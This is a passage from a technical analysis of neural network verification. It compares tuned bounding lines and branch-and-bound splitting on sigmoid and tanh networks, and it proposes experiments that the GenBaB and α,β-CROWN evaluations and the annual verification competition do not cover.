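Multiplying the counts by the averages gives the total time spent on successful proofs. For sigmoid, tuning raises this total from 150 to 365 seconds, an increase of about 5 seconds for each of the 40 extra proofs. Adding splitting raises it to 1,184 seconds, an increase of about 74 seconds for each of the 11 further proofs. For tanh, the increases per extra proof are about 4 seconds with tuning and 49 seconds with splitting.

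These figures leave out failed attempts, which add much more time to splitting than to tuning. A failed tuning attempt ends after its last gradient step, while splitting can continue until the 300-second limit. On the sigmoid networks, 68 images were neither verified nor refuted by an attack. If each used the full 300 seconds, splitting took about half an hour of computation per extra proof. On the tanh networks, with 85 undecided images and 7 extra proofs, it took about an hour.

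The time per proof depends heavily on the networks. On the CIFAR-10 networks, splitting found many more proofs within the same limit, so each would have required less time. The time also depends on the hardware. Shi and colleagues used an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti, a GPU from 2017. A newer one would process more subproblems in 300 seconds and might find more proofs by splitting. Tuning would finish sooner but would still stop after 100 steps.

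### The runs that are missing

A complete experiment would test all four combinations of tuning and splitting, each on or off, in the same tool. GenBaB's experiments cover three of them. The missing one is splitting with static lines, which would show how many of the 182 extra MNIST proofs from tuning could have come from splitting alone. This test should use GenBaB's rule for choosing neurons, since a poor rule could hide most of splitting's benefit. It should also keep the split multipliers, so that only the line parameters are switched off.

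A second experiment would give every setting the same amount of computation. Shi and colleagues note that α,β-CROWN without splits cannot use the remaining time to verify more images. That is true of the version they tested, but a verifier could spend the time on more gradient steps, several starting points, separate lines for each target or joint constraints on groups of neurons. Even with better lines, relaxing each neuron separately would limit how tight the bounds could be. So equal time might narrow the gap to splitting, but would probably not close it on networks such as the 4 × 100 sine network.

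Neither experiment has turned up in work from 2025 or 2026. Kern and colleagues compare static and tuned bounding lines, but without splitting in any setting. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* addresses how to choose which neuron to split, but in ReLU networks.

The annual verification competition tests tools under fairer conditions but does not make the missing comparison. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 all tools ran on hardware of equal cost, with the same time limit for each property after a correction for startup time. But the competition ranks whole tools, and each team chooses its own settings. A proof also earned the same ten points however long it took within the time limit, so the scores do not show whether a tool reached its answer by quick tuning or by a long search. Running α,β-CROWN at all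 four settings under these rules, and publishing the time for each property, would supply both missing experiments for the benchmarks that contain sigmoid or tanh.
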